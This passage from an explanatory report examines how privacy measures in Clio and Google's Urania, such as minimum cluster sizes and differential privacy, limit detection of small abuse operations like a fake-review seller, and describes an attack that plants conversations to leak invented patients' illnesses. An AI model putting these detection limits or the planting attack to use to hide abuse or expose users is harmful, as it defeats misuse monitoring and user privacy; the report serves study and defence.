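power ≤ e^(kε) α + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε at 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection power can't exceed about 2.7% for an operation with 10 accounts or 55% for the seller's 40 accounts. The δ term is usually negligible; at one in a million, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the seller's limit. With ε at 1, the formula gives more than 100% for any operation with five or more accounts, so it places no useful limit on detecting them.

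Noise on a single count is enough to produce these limits. Suppose a provider publishes the size of one cluster and wants to protect accounts that send up to 25 conversations each. With ε at 0.1, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 25 / 0.1, or 250 conversations. Even if a reader knew the cluster's normal size exactly, the alarm threshold would have to be about 978 conversations above it for noise alone to trigger an alarm only 1% of the time. The seller adds 1,000 conversations, so the published count would pass that threshold about 54% of the time. An operation with ten accounts sending 25 conversations each would add 250 and pass it 2.7% of the time.

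A reader can't get around the limit with a better algorithm or more computing power, because further analysis of a differentially private output can't weaken the guarantee. The limit also protects ten patients of the same clinic exactly as much as ten accounts run by a fraudster, because it applies to every small group.

### How much detail Urania gives up

Google's Urania implements differential privacy. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts each cluster's members, then skips any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold. For the remaining clusters, a language model assigns each sampled conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania bases each cluster's summary on noisy counts of those keywords.

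Liu and colleagues describe several ways to build the keyword list. Two of them take words from the private conversations, remove those that appear in too few conversations, and use a language model to reduce the rest to about 200. The names of the seller's six hotels would be very unlikely to make a list that short. Even if the seller's conversations filled a cluster, its keywords might be "hotel", "review" and "family", which would describe genuine requests equally well. Any prompt template the conversations shared would also be lost, because the list contains only keywords.

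Noise can also push an empty cluster past the size threshold. When this happens, Urania gives the cluster random keywords so that the output doesn't reveal that it was empty. A reader looking for small operations therefore can't be sure that a small published cluster corresponds to any real conversations.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation, not each account. If ε is 0.1 per conversation, a person with five conversations has an effective ε of 0.5, and one of the seller's accounts, with 25 conversations, has 2.5. For all 1,000 of the seller's conversations, ε is 100, which is far too high to limit a reader's ability to notice the seller. The loss of names and phrasing probably would prevent a reader from noticing, however.

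A provider could extend the guarantee to accounts by adding more noise or by limiting how many conversations each account contributes. In the running example, where the average account sends five conversations a week, a limit of five would have little effect on most users but would cut the seller's contribution from 1,000 conversations to 200.

Liu and colleagues measured what Urania loses by comparing its summaries with those of a simplified Clio on the same conversations. They compared shared phrases, topics and similarity of meaning, and had language models judge the summaries. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google paper that used Urania to study image requests, reports that evaluators in Liu and colleagues' comparison preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones. It also reports minimal leakage in a test of whether an outsider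 could tell that a given conversation was in the data. The preference is encouraging for studies of common uses but, like Clio's accuracy figures, it is weak evidence about small operations.

Releasing statistics separately for each attribute can also hide small operations. *SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania as a baseline, notes that earlier methods mostly do this. The seller's requests might be ordinary in language, topic and prompting style, and unusual only in the combination of all three. Separate noisy counts would not reveal that combination.

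### Anthropic's exemption for safety work

Anthropic avoids most of this loss in its own safety work, where the minimums don't apply and staff can trace clusters back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs also omit the automatic check for private information in labels. To compensate, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. Safety runs also cover some business traffic sent through Anthropic's programming interface, which the published research excludes. Both the safety runs and the research exclude some organisations because their contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

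The thresholds therefore mainly limit outside researchers, regulators and readers of published data. Anthropic's staff could look at a cluster of ten conversations from the hotel seller, but a regulator relying on published clusters would not know it existed. Finding no sign of review fraud in a 1% sample with a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations would be almost no evidence that no operation of the seller's size existed.

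The thresholds hide much less information about common uses. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) treated work tasks as clusters so that Clio's minimums would apply to them. It also repeated its analysis on larger groups of conversations and got similar results for many questions, such as how much different occupations use Claude.

The exemption raises a serious privacy concern because minimums protect people in small groups, and staff most want to examine small groups in safety runs. A cluster of 12 accounts might belong to fraudsters, but it might also belong to a support group for people with a rare disease or to activists planning a protest. Innocent users can't know whether staff have looked at their cluster, and they have little chance to object.

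Tamkin and colleagues warn that tools like Clio could be used to interfere with privacy or civil liberties, and that some users might find the system invasive even if it works as intended. Civil society experts they consulted also raised concerns about government access to the data. A government looking for a particular group of users would find a safety run more useful than a published table.

The Clio paper responds to the privacy concern by pointing to limits on the data and on who can see it. Staff need authorisation, the system works mainly with summaries rather than full conversations, Anthropic limits how long it keeps data, and Clio doesn't support analysis by location. The paper also argues that the public is better off knowing that the system exists. Another argument against minimum group sizes is that they would make safety runs miss the operations those runs are meant to find.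 Staff who searched for the same abuse by hand would have to read many more private conversations.

That argument justifies seeing small clusters, but it doesn't show that the access rules work. Outsiders can't check who opened which cluster or why. The privacy standards Anthropic published in 2026 cover data it shares with researchers and explicitly exclude its own internal use of the tool.

### What outside researchers saw in 2026

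In August 2026, Anthropic reported on the pilot that gave results from its tool to three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. In the running example, a sample that size would be 2.5% of one week's traffic and include about 25 of the seller's conversations. With a minimum cluster size of 50, an operation would need about 2,000 conversations that week for an even chance of appearing as its own cluster.

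In the pilot, the Stanford group studied how people collaborate with Claude, the Oxford group how they feel while using it, and METR how much time coding agents save. None of the three studies was designed to find operations, but some of the clusters described prohibited uses. Anthropic shared most of these clusters with the researchers and passed aggregated data on violations to its safety staff, but it withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Across the three studies, it altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed, to withhold such descriptions or for other reasons.

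Before publishing the results, Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to look for leaks, according to its appendix on the pilot. They had two weeks, the clusters and $1,000 in Claude credits. Their task was based on the "motivated intruder" in British data-protection guidance, a competent person who uses public sources to identify someone. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

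Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Both changes would make operations harder for outsiders to recognise. A higher minimum would hide more of them, and the new descriptions could omit a phrase that recurs across seemingly unrelated accounts, which is often the best evidence that one person controls them.

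Readers can also use subtraction to work out counts that a minimum was meant to hide. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The high-frustration category is too small to publish, but it must contain the one remaining conversation. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or organisation. A researcher could use the same method to work out how many conversations the minimums removed from a study, but not what those conversations were about.

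### Can thresholds leak?

Annamalai and colleagues doubt that minimum counts and automatic checks protect users well enough. They tested a local copy of Clio against an outsider who could add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. The outsider could learn an invented patient's illness in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The result depended heavily on the models and the amount of data. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the success rate fell to 2%, although every answer was still correct.

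In its standards for the pilot, Anthropic judged this kind of risk possible but far too difficult to be worth an attacker's effort. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and then pass automatic and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers in the programme, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and have a reason to interfere. They argue that the audit didn't test this case, and that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger adversary than the one that seems most likely.

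When Annamalai and colleagues reported their findings, Anthropic questioned how realistic the scenario was but acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access. The researchers think these measures will not be enough without a formal privacy guarantee. One of them, Kairouz, also helped develop Urania, which offers such a guarantee.

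A 2% success rate would hardly matter in most usage statistics, but it could be serious for a patient whose illness became public. The tests used invented patients and a reconstruction of Clio, so they don't show that anyone has obtained real users' data. They do show that a minimum count doesn't guarantee privacy, because its protection depends on the conversations in a cluster coming from separate people who are unaware of one another. Replacing it with account-level differential privacy would remove that dependence, but with ε at 0.1 it would also cap any outsider's chance of detecting the hotel seller at 55%.

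### Ways to recover small operations

Providers can reduce the loss without removing protection for everyone. Four options suit different kinds of operation.

| Option | What it helps reveal | What it still hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | small clusters, to approved readers | small clusters, from the public | more people see sensitive results |
| Minimum on accounts only | many accounts with few conversations each | a few very active accounts | smaller clusters become visible |
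| Longer windows | operations that continue for weeks | short operations | delay and longer data retention |
| Private alerts | small clusters, to safety staff | all small clusters, from outsiders | staff examine rare conversations |

With tiered access, a provider sets different minimums for different readers. In a 10% sample, approved researchers with a minimum of 25 accounts would see the seller's accounts if they formed their own cluster, while the public, with a minimum of 100, would not. The drawback is the extra work. Anthropic described its pilot, which had only one level of access, as slow and resource-intensive, partly because staff checked every cluster by hand. Approved readers would also need rules on what they may publish, or the public would soon see the smaller clusters too.

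A minimum on accounts alone is easier to introduce. If the provider replaced a minimum of 50 conversations with one of 25 accounts, the chance that the seller's cluster survives in a 5% sample would rise from 52% to 94%. This would reduce privacy only slightly, since a minimum of 25 accounts rules out a cluster made up of one person's conversations. But operations with only a few busy accounts would remain hidden, however much they sent. The resellers Clio found used "several" accounts, so a minimum of 25 would probably have hidden them from an outside researcher.

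A single person with enough accounts can also meet an account minimum. The seller's 40 accounts, for example, would pass a minimum of 25. This helps detection, but the minimum protects privacy less than a minimum of 25 people would.

Longer windows help when the sample is small. In a 1% sample, it would take about five weeks for 50 of the seller's conversations to appear, and they would come from about 29 of the 40 accounts. During those weeks, the seller could produce 5,000 fake reviews. A longer window wouldn't help reveal an operation that lasted one week.

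Under differential privacy, repeated releases also weaken protection. If an account is active during ten weekly releases, each with an ε of 0.1, its combined ε is 1. At that level the formula no longer limits detection of the seller, but ordinary long-term users also get a much weaker guarantee. Anthropic reduces a related risk in its research programme by drawing a new random sample for each study, and says it would reconsider its privacy standards if it supported research that followed usage over time.

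With private alerts, a program would examine the clusters that the minimums hide and report suspicious ones to authorised staff, but not to researchers. Anthropic already passes on violations that appear in research results, but clusters below the minimum never appear there. If 1,000 clusters were hidden each week and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have about ten false alerts to check. Those alerts would involve the unusual users the minimums were meant to protect, so the privacy objection to safety runs applies here too.

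Regulators and researchers would still have to trust the provider's account of what the alerts found. An outside auditor could test the system without seeing any user's cluster by planting test operations of known sizes and learning only which ones triggered an alert.
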